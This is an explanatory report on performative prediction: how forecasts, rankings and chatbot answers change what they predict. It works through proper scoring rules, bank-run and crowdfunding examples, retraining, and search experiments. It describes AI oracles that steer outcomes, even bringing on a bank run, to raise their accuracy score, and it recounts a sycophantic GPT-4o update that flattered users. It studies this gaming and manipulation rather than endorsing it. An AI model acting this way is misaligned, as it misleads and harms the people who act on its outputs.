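# AI systems that benefit from the reactions their own published outputs provoke

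## How a publisher can gain from reactions to its own output

People act on forecasts, analysis and advice, and their actions can change what was forecast. For example, depositors might withdraw their money after a newspaper predicts trouble at their bank, or shareholders might sell after an analyst calls a share overpriced. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction whose publication or use changes the probability of what it predicts. The effect is old and mostly innocent, but it creates an incentive problem when the publisher gains from the reaction, because the most profitable thing to publish may not be the most accurate or useful.

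An AI system can gain from reactions to its own output when developers score it on forecasts that people read and act on, connect it to a trading account, or train it on users' ratings of its answers. Answers alone can have enough influence for this to happen, so it can also happen with oracles, AI systems restricted to answering questions, which some safety researchers favour because they take no other action in the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of an AI system whose share price predictions might affect whether people buy or sell, and so whether the predictions come true.

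This report uses "publisher" for any person, firm or machine that issues a forecast, analysis or recommendation others can act on, because the same incentives apply to all of them. A publisher has a stake if it gains or loses from the reaction to its output other than through its accuracy score. It is steering if it chooses an output for its effect on people or outcomes rather than for its truth or usefulness.

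### The loop

A publisher issues a report, q, an audience reads it and reacts, and the publisher gains or loses from the reaction. U(q) is the publisher's payoff from that reaction, averaged over the possible outcomes. When q is a forecast of a yes-or-no event, it is a probability, such as 0.3, and f(q) is the event's actual probability once q is public. For a research report on a company or an answer from a chatbot, q stands for the whole text, which makes the notation looser. In both cases, the questions are which q gives the highest U(q) and whether an honest publisher would have issued it.

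The shape of f shows how the audience influences the event. Announcing a 30 per cent chance of rain does not change the weather, so f is flat. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) gives inflation as a case where f rises with q, because people who expect higher prices buy goods before their cash loses value, and the buying drives prices up. With traffic, f can fall as q rises. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) observe in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a forecast of a jam may send drivers onto other roads.

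In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the forecaster knows f, but the client who pays for the forecast does not. This is a strong assumption for any human economist, though perhaps less so for a very capable AI system that can learn from millions of past reactions. The client is in a weak position because it sees the forecast q and the later outcome, but not what would have happened if the forecaster had issued a different forecast.

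### A better accuracy score

Clients who pay for forecasts generally want honest ones. The standard way to get them is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives honest probabilities the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His answer, the quadratic or Brier score, is a penalty of (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

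Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent and that nothing it publishes will change this. Its expected penalty is:

- for an honest report of 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- for an exaggerated report of 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Hedging down to 0.5 also costs 0.25. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected penalty works out at (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only (q − p)², which vanishes when q equals p. The squaring matters here. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and y, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for declaring rain certain, and would always exaggerate. (Oesterheld and colleagues write the quadratic score as a reward instead of a penalty. For a yes-or-no event theirs equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty, so it ranks forecasts identically.)

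Proper scores are in everyday use. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two public forecasting platforms that use them. Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score is also the usual loss function for training large language models to predict text.

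In 1956, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of what makes a score proper. He also stated an assumption, quoted by Boeken and colleagues, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Without that assumption, p is no longer a fixed number but a function of the forecast, f(q). The leftover part of the penalty becomes f(q)(1 − f(q)), which the forecaster can shrink by making the event easier to predict.

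Oesterheld and colleagues give a stylised example of a bank run. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability q that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. An invented response curve, f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9), gives the true probability after readers react. After a forecast of 30 per cent, the true probability is about 25 per cent, and after a forecast of 75 per cent, it is about 77 per cent. Only forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are still correct once readers have reacted.

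Any of the three forecasts would be honest, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.24 at 60 per cent and 0.09 at either 10 or 90. A system rewarded only for accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid 60 per cent. Its score gives it no reason to choose between 10 and 90, although the bank probably survives in one case and probably fails in the other. The system gains from its readers' reaction even though it has no stake in the bank.

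### A position in a market

A publisher can also bet on the reaction. An investor who owns a share has a long position and gains when the price rises. An investor with a short position gains when the price falls. The investor opens a short position by borrowing shares and selling them straight away, and closes it by buying the same number of shares and returning them to the lender. Traders call closing a short position covering.

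The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales explains the arithmetic. An investor who borrows shares, sells them at $60 and buys them back at $40 makes $20 a share before fees. If the price rises to $80, the investor loses $20 a share. A short seller's possible loss has no limit, since a price can in theory rise forever, whereas an investor who buys shares can lose no more than the sum invested. The short seller also pays interest on the borrowed shares and owes the lender any dividend. Because these costs add up over time, a fast fall in price earns the short seller more than a slow one of the same size.

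Activist short sellers are investors who take a short position in a company and then publish a critical report on it. In June 2026, one accused Gildan Activewear, a clothing company, of channel stuffing. The Canadian Press' *Gildan share price drops more than 20 per cent* (2026) defines this as inflating sales figures by allocating more goods to distributors or retailers than they can realistically sell. Gildan did not address the allegation directly, but said it was confident that its disclosures were accurate and comprehensive. Its shares closed that day at $50.34, down 18.77 per cent, according to RTTNews' *Gildan Activewear Stock Drops Following Short Seller Report; Co. Reaffirms 2026 Guidance*.

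Those two figures imply a previous close of about $62. A hypothetical short seller who had sold 100,000 borrowed shares at that price and covered at the end of the day would have gained roughly $1.16 million before costs. The gain would have come long before any auditor or court could settle whether the allegation was true. U(q) here depends on what other investors believe for a few hours.

Some firms more or less describe the loop in their fine print. Institutional Investor reported two examples in *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (August 2026), published two months after a US jury convicted Left, a well-known short seller, of securities fraud. Muddy Waters warns readers that it plans to start covering a substantial majority of its short positions, "possibly all", as soon as it publishes a report. Kerrisdale Capital, in a notice that is partly a protest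 against the case, tells readers to assume it has shorted heavily just before publication and will buy the shares back just after.

### Approval and attention

A publisher may want readers to like what it publishes, or to keep reading. For AI systems, the clearest documented case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them using a mix of reward signals, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

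The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back on April 28, three days after completing the release. The company tentatively concluded that several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

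In this loop, q is an answer, the audience is a single user, and U(q) is a reward in training. The system gains only in the sense that training makes highly rated kinds of answers more frequent, which doesn't require it to want to please anybody. OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to launch the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

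Unlike an accuracy score, approval can be given before the outcome is known. A forecast of a bank run is eventually right or wrong, whereas a user who gets bad but flattering advice about a quarrel or a business plan approves it at once, and quite possibly nobody ever checks how the advice turned out.

### Influence, inside information and lies

Much useful publishing changes outcomes, often intentionally. When a weather service warns of a storm, people leave and fewer die. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can arrange follow-up care and prevent it. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra resources. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of influence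 that the institution intends.

Such warnings score badly on accuracy. Suppose a hospital model puts the risk of readmission at 80 per cent and the follow-up care it prompts lowers the risk to 20 per cent. The expected Brier penalty is 0.52, about twice the 0.25 that a forecaster gets for answering "50 per cent" to every question. A hospital that paid for accuracy alone would discourage warnings that help prevent readmissions.

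Harmful influence is not necessarily steering. Fybish and Susnjak also discuss models that predict death, where a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. That is a serious failure, but it can happen without anyone having chosen the estimate to cause the death. As a rough test, a publisher is steering if it would have issued a different q had the reaction been worth nothing to it. Some cases are grey, but a weather service that believes the risk is 40 per cent and announces 70 per cent to get people to act is steering, whether or not its motives are good.

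Unlike an activist short seller, an insider trades on a confidential fact that belongs to someone else, such as an employer's unannounced merger, and doesn't need to publish anything. An activist short seller may base a report entirely on public documents. The valuable private fact is that the report is about to appear, which is a fact the short seller created. Securities law has a separate term, scalping, for trading on the price effect of one's own recommendation without adequate disclosure.

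Lying is the easiest of these to confuse with steering because many of the worst cases involve both, but a publisher with a stake need not be lying. In May 2026 a small firm, Culper Research, published a 40-page report on the chipmaker Nvidia that highlighted its chief executive's ties to a former television reporter. In November, Nvidia lost $450 billion in value over two days after revelations about the same relationship, according to CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties*. Hong (2026) reports in *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* that Culper had shorted the stock in May and that the bet paid off six months later. A gain that comes with later news looks more like a reward for having been right than a profit from readers' first reaction, like the one the imaginary Gildan trade would have earned.

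A publisher can also steer outcomes without making a false statement. In the bank example, the owner of the AI system might have shorted the bank's shares before the system publishes a 90 per cent chance of a run. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because once readers have seen the forecast, the probability of a run really is 90 per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent would have been just as accurate, and the bank would probably have survived. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it undesirable for a forecaster to have an incentive to favour some outcomes over others, even if it is otherwise approximately accurate.

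## Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would provoke reactions that invalidated it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) open their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, with this argument and ask whether it makes all prediction about society guesswork.

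### Can a public forecast be correct?

A generation later, Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon were more hopeful. In two papers published in 1954, they concluded that a public prediction can in principle come true, provided that the outcome depends continuously on the prediction. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* and distinguished private predictions, which don't change events, from public ones, which can. Simon studied election forecasts, which can win votes for the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or for the one behind (an underdog effect).

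Suppose a pollster publishes q, a candidate's predicted share of the vote, and f(q) is the share the candidate gets once voters have read the poll. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the gap f(q) − q is zero or positive when q is 0, and zero or negative when q is 1. If f is continuous, the gap cannot change sign without passing through zero, so it is zero for at least one q. Publishing that q gives a correct forecast, called a fixed point of f. For a single number, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to many numbers at once, such as all the prices in an economy.

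Continuity here means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Boeken and colleagues give an example where the outcome does jump. A forecaster publishes the probability that there will be many Covid-19 infections. If that probability is above one half, policy makers order social distancing, which always works. Otherwise they do nothing and infections soar. A forecast of 90 per cent is therefore wrong because it prevents the outbreak, and one of 10 per cent is wrong because it lets the outbreak happen. No published probability can be right, although the forecaster could correctly say what would happen with and without distancing.

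The jump is somewhat artificial, since real governments do not act with certainty at an exact threshold. If the chance of distancing rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent as the forecast goes from 45 to 55 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent is correct, because it leaves the government equally likely to act or not. A little unpredictability in the audience's response is enough to make a correct forecast possible again, but in this case a forecast of 50 per cent is not much use for planning hospital beds.

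Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious limit. In his model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

The fixed-point argument also doesn't show which forecast to publish when several would be correct, as 10, 60 and 90 per cent all were in the bank-run example. Sometimes the choice of forecast becomes a way for people to coordinate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became the industry's shared roadmap. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because firms believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Sarma and colleagues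 think forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) also affect what they predict. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed up development.

### Where retraining leads

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source that the model cannot affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually retrain a model on newer data when its predictions go wrong because conditions have changed. But if the model caused the change, the retrained model will cause another one.

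In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people are using the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a developer can lower the risk by fitting the data better or by changing the data. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

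- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so this is a fixed point.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

A developer can check stability from existing data. Checking optimality is harder, because the data don't directly show what would have happened under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there give the developer no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

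Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly the world reacts. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. They measure the distribution's movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of soil.

Their main theorem states that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the data or parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero when this number is below 1.

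Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never converge if any one of the conditions fails. They also give an example with the same structure as the Covid case, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. The prediction with the lowest squared error is one half, even though the prediction fully determines the outcome.

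The distinction between stable and optimal models matters less when the influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, ε measures the strength of the influence, and γ measures the curvature of the loss. However, the guarantee requires enough curvature, and it loosens as ε grows. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can, in general, be far from optimal.

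### A worked example

Suppose a website publishes the probability q that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and people are keener to back campaigns that they expect to succeed. The true probability after publication is f(q) = 0.4 + 0.3q, so it ranges from 40 per cent if the site forecasts certain failure to 70 per cent if it forecasts certain success. (The campaign is invented, but the formula is a special case of a coin-flip example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper.)

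The site starts by publishing 40 per cent for many similar campaigns and finds that 52 per cent succeed. It retrains and publishes 52 per cent, and 55.6 per cent succeed. The next two rounds bring 56.7 and 57.0 per cent. Each round removes 70 per cent of the remaining error, because ε is 0.3 and, for squared error, γ and β are equal. The process closes in on the fixed point:

q = 0.4 + 0.3q, so 0.7q = 0.4 and q = 4/7 ≈ 0.571

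A site that knew f could get a better accuracy score. Its expected Brier penalty is:

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q²
= q² + (1 − 2q)f(q)
= q² + (1 − 2q)(0.4 + 0.3q)
= 0.4q² − 0.5q + 0.4

The slope of this curve is 0.8q − 0.5, which is zero at q = 0.625. So the performatively optimal forecast is 62.5 per cent, although the true probability is then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.625 = 58.75 per cent. The table compares the penalties at the two forecasts:

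| Forecast q | True probability f(q) | Misstatement, (q − f)² | Uncertainty, f(1 − f) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.571 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.24490 | 0.24490 |
| 0.625 | 0.5875 | 0.00141 | 0.24234 | 0.24375 |

When the site exaggerates its prediction, it makes the event slightly more certain, and it gains more from the reduced uncertainty than it loses from the misstatement. The site is therefore steering the campaigns, although it has no stake in them.

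The gain is only about half of one per cent of the penalty, and a forecaster that is cautious or optimises only roughly might well ignore it. But the distortion grows quickly as the forecast's influence on the outcome increases. If the response were f(q) = 0.35 + 0.4q, the fixed point would move only slightly, to 58.3 per cent, but the optimal forecast would jump to 75 per cent, with a true probability of 65 per cent. Small distortions are also hard to detect. In the original example, an auditor comparing forecasts of 62.5 per cent with the actual success rate would need roughly 700 similar campaigns before the gap reached two standard errors.

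The distinction between correct and optimal forecasts did not matter in the 1954 papers, because a forecaster who predicts a price exactly has no error left to reduce. But a forecaster who gives a correct probability still incurs a penalty for uncertainty.

### What the theory has and has not settled

Ordinary retraining would take the crowdfunding site to 57.1 per cent and leave it there. To find 62.5 per cent, the site would have to know how people react to its forecasts, or vary the forecasts and observe the reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that finding an optimum is usually much harder than finding a stable point, because it requires exploring the whole map from models to data. Step-by-step methods are guaranteed to find an optimum only if the performative risk is convex (shaped like a single bowl). Perdomo and colleagues showed that the risk may not be convex even when the loss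 and the reaction are both well behaved. Miller and colleagues identified conditions that make it convex.

These obstacles shrink as the publisher learns more about its audience. Kehrenberg and colleagues propose sorting problems by how much the developer knows about D. A developer who can simulate people's reactions in enough detail can train a nearly optimal model without testing it on the real world. This would be hard for a small website, but perhaps not for the operator of an AI system that keeps records of millions of conversations.

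The basic theory also assumes that people react to the tenth forecast exactly as if it were the first. In practice, readers who notice that a site exaggerates may stop believing it, which would flatten f and reduce the reward for exaggerating. Some models include memory and loss of trust, but a fixed response curve remains the standard starting point.

There is also disagreement about the goal. In their review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, influence can be a good thing that developers should use, while on the "mitigation" view, developers should model people's reactions and counteract them. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape a model until it loses credibility, and mitigation may forgo benefits. Performative risk cannot settle this, because it measures only how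 well a model predicts, not whether the world it helps to produce is good.

### Performative power

How much a publisher can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a quantity. Let z(u) be the current data about a person u, such as the hours spent watching a certain kind of video, and let z_a(u) be what the data would be if the firm took action a. Performative power is:

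P = the largest value, over the firm's possible actions a, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))]

An investigator can put a lower limit on P by measuring the effect of any single action, without defining the market or knowing the firm's goals. That was much of its appeal to Hardt and colleagues, who had antitrust cases against digital platforms in mind.

They use performative power to separate learning from steering. If a firm switches from model φ to model θ, its new risk is the loss of θ on the existing data plus the change in loss caused by θ shifting the data. Learning reduces the first term and steering reduces the second. When the crowdfunding site moves from 57.1 to 62.5 per cent, its loss on the existing data rises by 0.0029, but the shift in the data lowers its loss by 0.0040. A video platform can learn which channels viewers like, or it can steer viewers towards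 material that makes their behaviour easier to predict and sell.

A firm with little performative power can gain little from steering people instead of just learning from its data. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that simply fits its existing data has a risk at most 4LP above the performative optimum, so the possible gain from steering disappears as performative power, P, goes to zero. They compare a firm with little performative power to a price taker, a seller in a competitive market that must accept the going price. A firm with high performative power is more like a price maker, which can move the price and takes this into account in its decisions.

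Competition can eliminate a firm's power over the people it assesses. In one model, people adjust their own features to win a firm's approval, as loan applicants do with a bank. A monopolist can make them go to as much trouble as the service is worth to them over their next-best option. If two firms offer identical services and applicants choose whichever treats them better, each firm's power falls to zero in equilibrium. Both have already lowered their standards until they only break even, and if either raised its standard, applicants would go to the other. The proof assumes a single measured feature and effortless switching, but people who have used one AI assistant for years probably would not switch so easily.

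Hardt and colleagues also consider many firms that share an audience equally. As the number of firms grows, their equilibrium approaches a stable point, whereas firms that collude choose a performative optimum, as a monopolist would. The crowdfunding example shows how this might work for forecasters, if the true probability depends on the average of several sites' forecasts and each site maximises its own accuracy score. A single site publishes 62.5 per cent. The equilibrium is 59.1 per cent with two sites and 57.5 per cent with ten, close to the honest forecast of 57.1 per cent. However, ten services that run on the same AI model might behave more like a single publisher.

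### An experiment on online search

A search ranking is an implicit prediction of which result a user will want, and it also affects what the user clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect with a browser extension called Powermeter. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or combined these changes.

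Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning. Nearly 99 per cent were on Google. Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one position. Moving it down two positions reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half its traffic. By Hardt and colleagues' definition, Google's performative power over clicks on the top result was therefore at least 0.27 for this group.

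A European Commission case against Google motivated the study. Google, which had a stake in where people went, had demoted rival price-comparison services while giving its own a prominent box. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated that, on the roughly 3 per cent of searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place, combined with the boxes and advertisements, reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

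In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks on average. Judging a search engine's rankings by clicks alone would therefore make most of them appear right. Quality still mattered, since the result Google had ranked first received more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

The researchers had approached the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. The experiment also measured reactions to occasional, unnoticed changes, whereas people might leave a search engine that gave them worse results all the time. An earlier experiment on Bing, which featured in the Commission's case, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

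### People who believe an AI has predicted them

A prediction can influence people even if they never see it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking box B alone. Someone who trusts the predictor may still take only box B, reasoning that only people who do so will get the $3.

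In the first study, 41 per cent of participants took only box B when they believed that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42 to 45 per cent did so with an AI and about 15 per cent with a random generator. The AI was not actually predicting anything, and participants had no information about its accuracy, but on average they guessed that it would be right about 62 per cent of the time. In a third study of hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attend another job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. So the influence seems to come more from belief in a competent predictor than from anything special about machines.

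Study 4 had 201 people play five rounds, with feedback after each. The supposed AI always predicted that about half of them would take only box B and that the rest would take both boxes. The predictions for each group never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. The increase came from the second group, in which fewer and fewer people took only box B. By the last round, about 69 per cent of that group took both.

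Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but faith in the AI probably did not drive the increase. In that group box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had a good reason to change. People learned from payoffs that the prediction had set. Some faith did persist, since 31 per cent still took only box B in the last round, twice the rate with a random generator. An observer who saw only the AI's improving track record might conclude that it was getting better at prediction, when in fact people had adapted to it.

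We can't infer from either experiment how far an AI system's forecast would move a market. People lose almost nothing by clicking on the second-best search result, and the most anyone could win in a round of the box game was $4. More importantly, nobody in either experiment could profit from other people's mistakes. If a forecast pushes a share price too low, other traders can buy the share and push the price back up. Or they may expect further selling and sell too, which makes the fall worse. Naito and Shirado deliberately left out this kind of strategic interaction. The predictions they studied were also about individuals and stayed hidden until after the choice, whereas a market forecast is public and thousands of people can react to it and to one another. Estimating its effect requires data on prices and trades around the publication of real forecasts.

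## Why a forecaster paid only for accuracy still gains by steering

The crowdfunding site improved its accuracy score by publishing 62.5 per cent when the honest forecast was 57.1 per cent, although it had no stake in any campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is normal. A proper scoring rule usually does not keep an oracle honest once people act on its answers.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

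1. The forecaster publishes whichever forecast has the highest expected score.
2. The forecast changes the probability of the event.
3. The forecaster knows how it does so, which means that it knows the response curve f.
4. The score pays more, on average, for an honest forecast of a near-certain event than for an honest forecast of an uncertain one.

If all four conditions hold, the forecaster can raise its score by moving the forecast closer to the truth or by moving the event closer to certainty. The forecast that scores best is a compromise between the two, so it is usually somewhat wrong, even by the forecaster's own estimate. It also pushes people towards whichever outcome is easier to predict, which can cause harm.

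No one can avoid this conclusion by designing a strictly proper score without the fourth property. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the event has probability p. Under the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 for a certain event and 0.5 for a coin flip. G curves upwards like this under every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest forecast maximises the expected score when the forecast has no influence). To see why, suppose that half of all days have a 10 per cent chance of rain and the other half have a 90 per cent chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should say 50 per cent every day, which earns G(0.5) on average. One who can tell them apart would get the same average by saying 50 per cent every day, so a strictly proper rule must give the honest forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent a higher average score. The average of G(0.1) and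 G(0.9) is therefore higher than G(0.5).

Treutlein and Hudson worked on an earlier blog post about these results, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. One reader wondered whether a score with a flat G would remove the incentive to seek certainty. It would, but it would also score an informed forecaster no higher than an ignorant one, so forecasters would have no reason to report what they know. In weather forecasting, the reward for certainty is useful because forecasters can earn it only by learning more about the weather. A forecaster with influence can also earn it by changing the event.

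### The bank run

In the bank-run example, the true probability of a run after the newspaper's AI system forecasts q is f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9). The honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under the quadratic score, the system's expected score is a reward for certainty minus a charge for misstatement:

expected score = [f(q)² + (1 − f(q))²] − 2(q − f(q))²

| Forecast of a run | True probability | Reward for certainty | Charge for misstatement | Score |
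|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It overstates the probability by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers its score by 0.006, but it gains 0.078 over an honest forecast of 90 per cent because the outcome is more certain. The best forecast that keeps a run unlikely is about 3 per cent, and it scores only 0.844. So a system that maximises its accuracy score brings on the run.

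The forecaster scores best by predicting a run because a run is slightly easier to predict. The probability of a run never falls below about 8 per cent, however low the forecast, whereas a forecast of certain failure leaves the bank only a 5.4 per cent chance of survival. The depositors' interests are not part of the calculation. If the middle fixed point were 40 per cent instead of 60, the curve would be mirrored, and the best forecast would be that a run is impossible.

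A run on the bank is still likely under the logarithmic score, even though its penalty for false certainty has no limit. The best forecast is then about 97 per cent, and a run follows with a probability of about 94 per cent.

The response curve assumes that readers' behavior shifts almost one for one with the forecast, and few newspapers have that much authority over depositors. But authority could matter a lot in a bank run, because each depositor's best choice depends on what the others are about to do.

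### An accuracy score as a set of bets

The earlier post explains the argument more intuitively. Paying a forecaster by a proper scoring rule is equivalent to offering a trader a series of securities at different prices, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. A trader who thinks the event is 60 per cent likely buys every security that costs 60 cents or less, so the highest price the trader pays shows how likely they think the event is.

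Suppose one security is for sale at each whole cent, so the trader now owns sixty. The next one costs 61 cents and would lose a cent on average if the probability stayed at 60 per cent. But suppose other people see the purchase and their reaction raises the probability to 60.5 per cent. The new security then loses only half a cent on average, while the sixty already owned gain half a cent each, or 30 cents in total. The trader therefore keeps buying, and the price at which the trader stops no longer shows how likely the trader thought the event was.

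A forecaster paid only for accuracy has no outside bet on the event, but the scoring rule works much like one.

### How general the result is

The bank example has several honest forecasts and uses the quadratic score, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that neither is needed for a forecaster to gain by steering. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response curve that has p* as its only fixed point and gives some other forecast a higher score.

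Their proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true exactly, so f(q) = q. There the forecaster can set the event's probability to any value, and because G curves upwards, some other forecast always scores higher than p*. The proof then changes the world so that it pulls every forecast slightly back towards p*. Only p* is now honest, but if the pull is weak enough, the other forecast still scores higher. For example, let f(q) = 0.85q + 0.09, whose only fixed point is 60 per cent. The honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. A forecast of 100 per cent makes the event 94 per cent likely and has an expected score of 0.88.

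A system that maximises a proper score will not necessarily report a fixed point, even when there is only one and it is harmless. Using an oracle only in such cases may therefore fail to protect people.

Their second result concerns how common such cases are. If someone draws a smooth response curve at random, from a distribution that doesn't favour particular values or slopes, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal. The reason is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event. Let g be the slope of G, and let g′ be its curvature. At the best forecast, a small change in q cannot raise the score, and this condition works out as:

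q − f(q) = f′(q) × g(q)/g′(q)

The left side of the equation is the misstatement. On the right side, f′(q) is the forecaster's influence, g measures how much it gains from extra certainty, and g′ measures how heavily it is penalised for being wrong. For the quadratic score, g/g′ is q − ½. In the crowdfunding example, the influence was 0.3 and the best forecast was 0.625, so the formula gives 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375, which is the gap between the published 62.5 per cent and the true 58.75 per cent.

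The misstatement is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if g is zero there, which for the quadratic score means a forecast of 50 per cent. A randomly drawn curve almost never satisfies either condition at a fixed point. The theorem leaves out forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent because such a forecast is both honest and optimal if it makes its predicted outcome certain.

The same formula limits how dishonest the best forecast can be. If L is the steepest slope of f, then:

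|q − f(q)| ≤ L × (the largest value of |g/g′|)

The limit is L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score, so the logarithmic score allows less than half as much misstatement. When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the distance between it and the best forecast is at most the same limit divided by 1 − L. A bound of the same form holds for any number of outcomes: the inaccuracy is at most the influence times the slope of the score, divided by the score's curvature.

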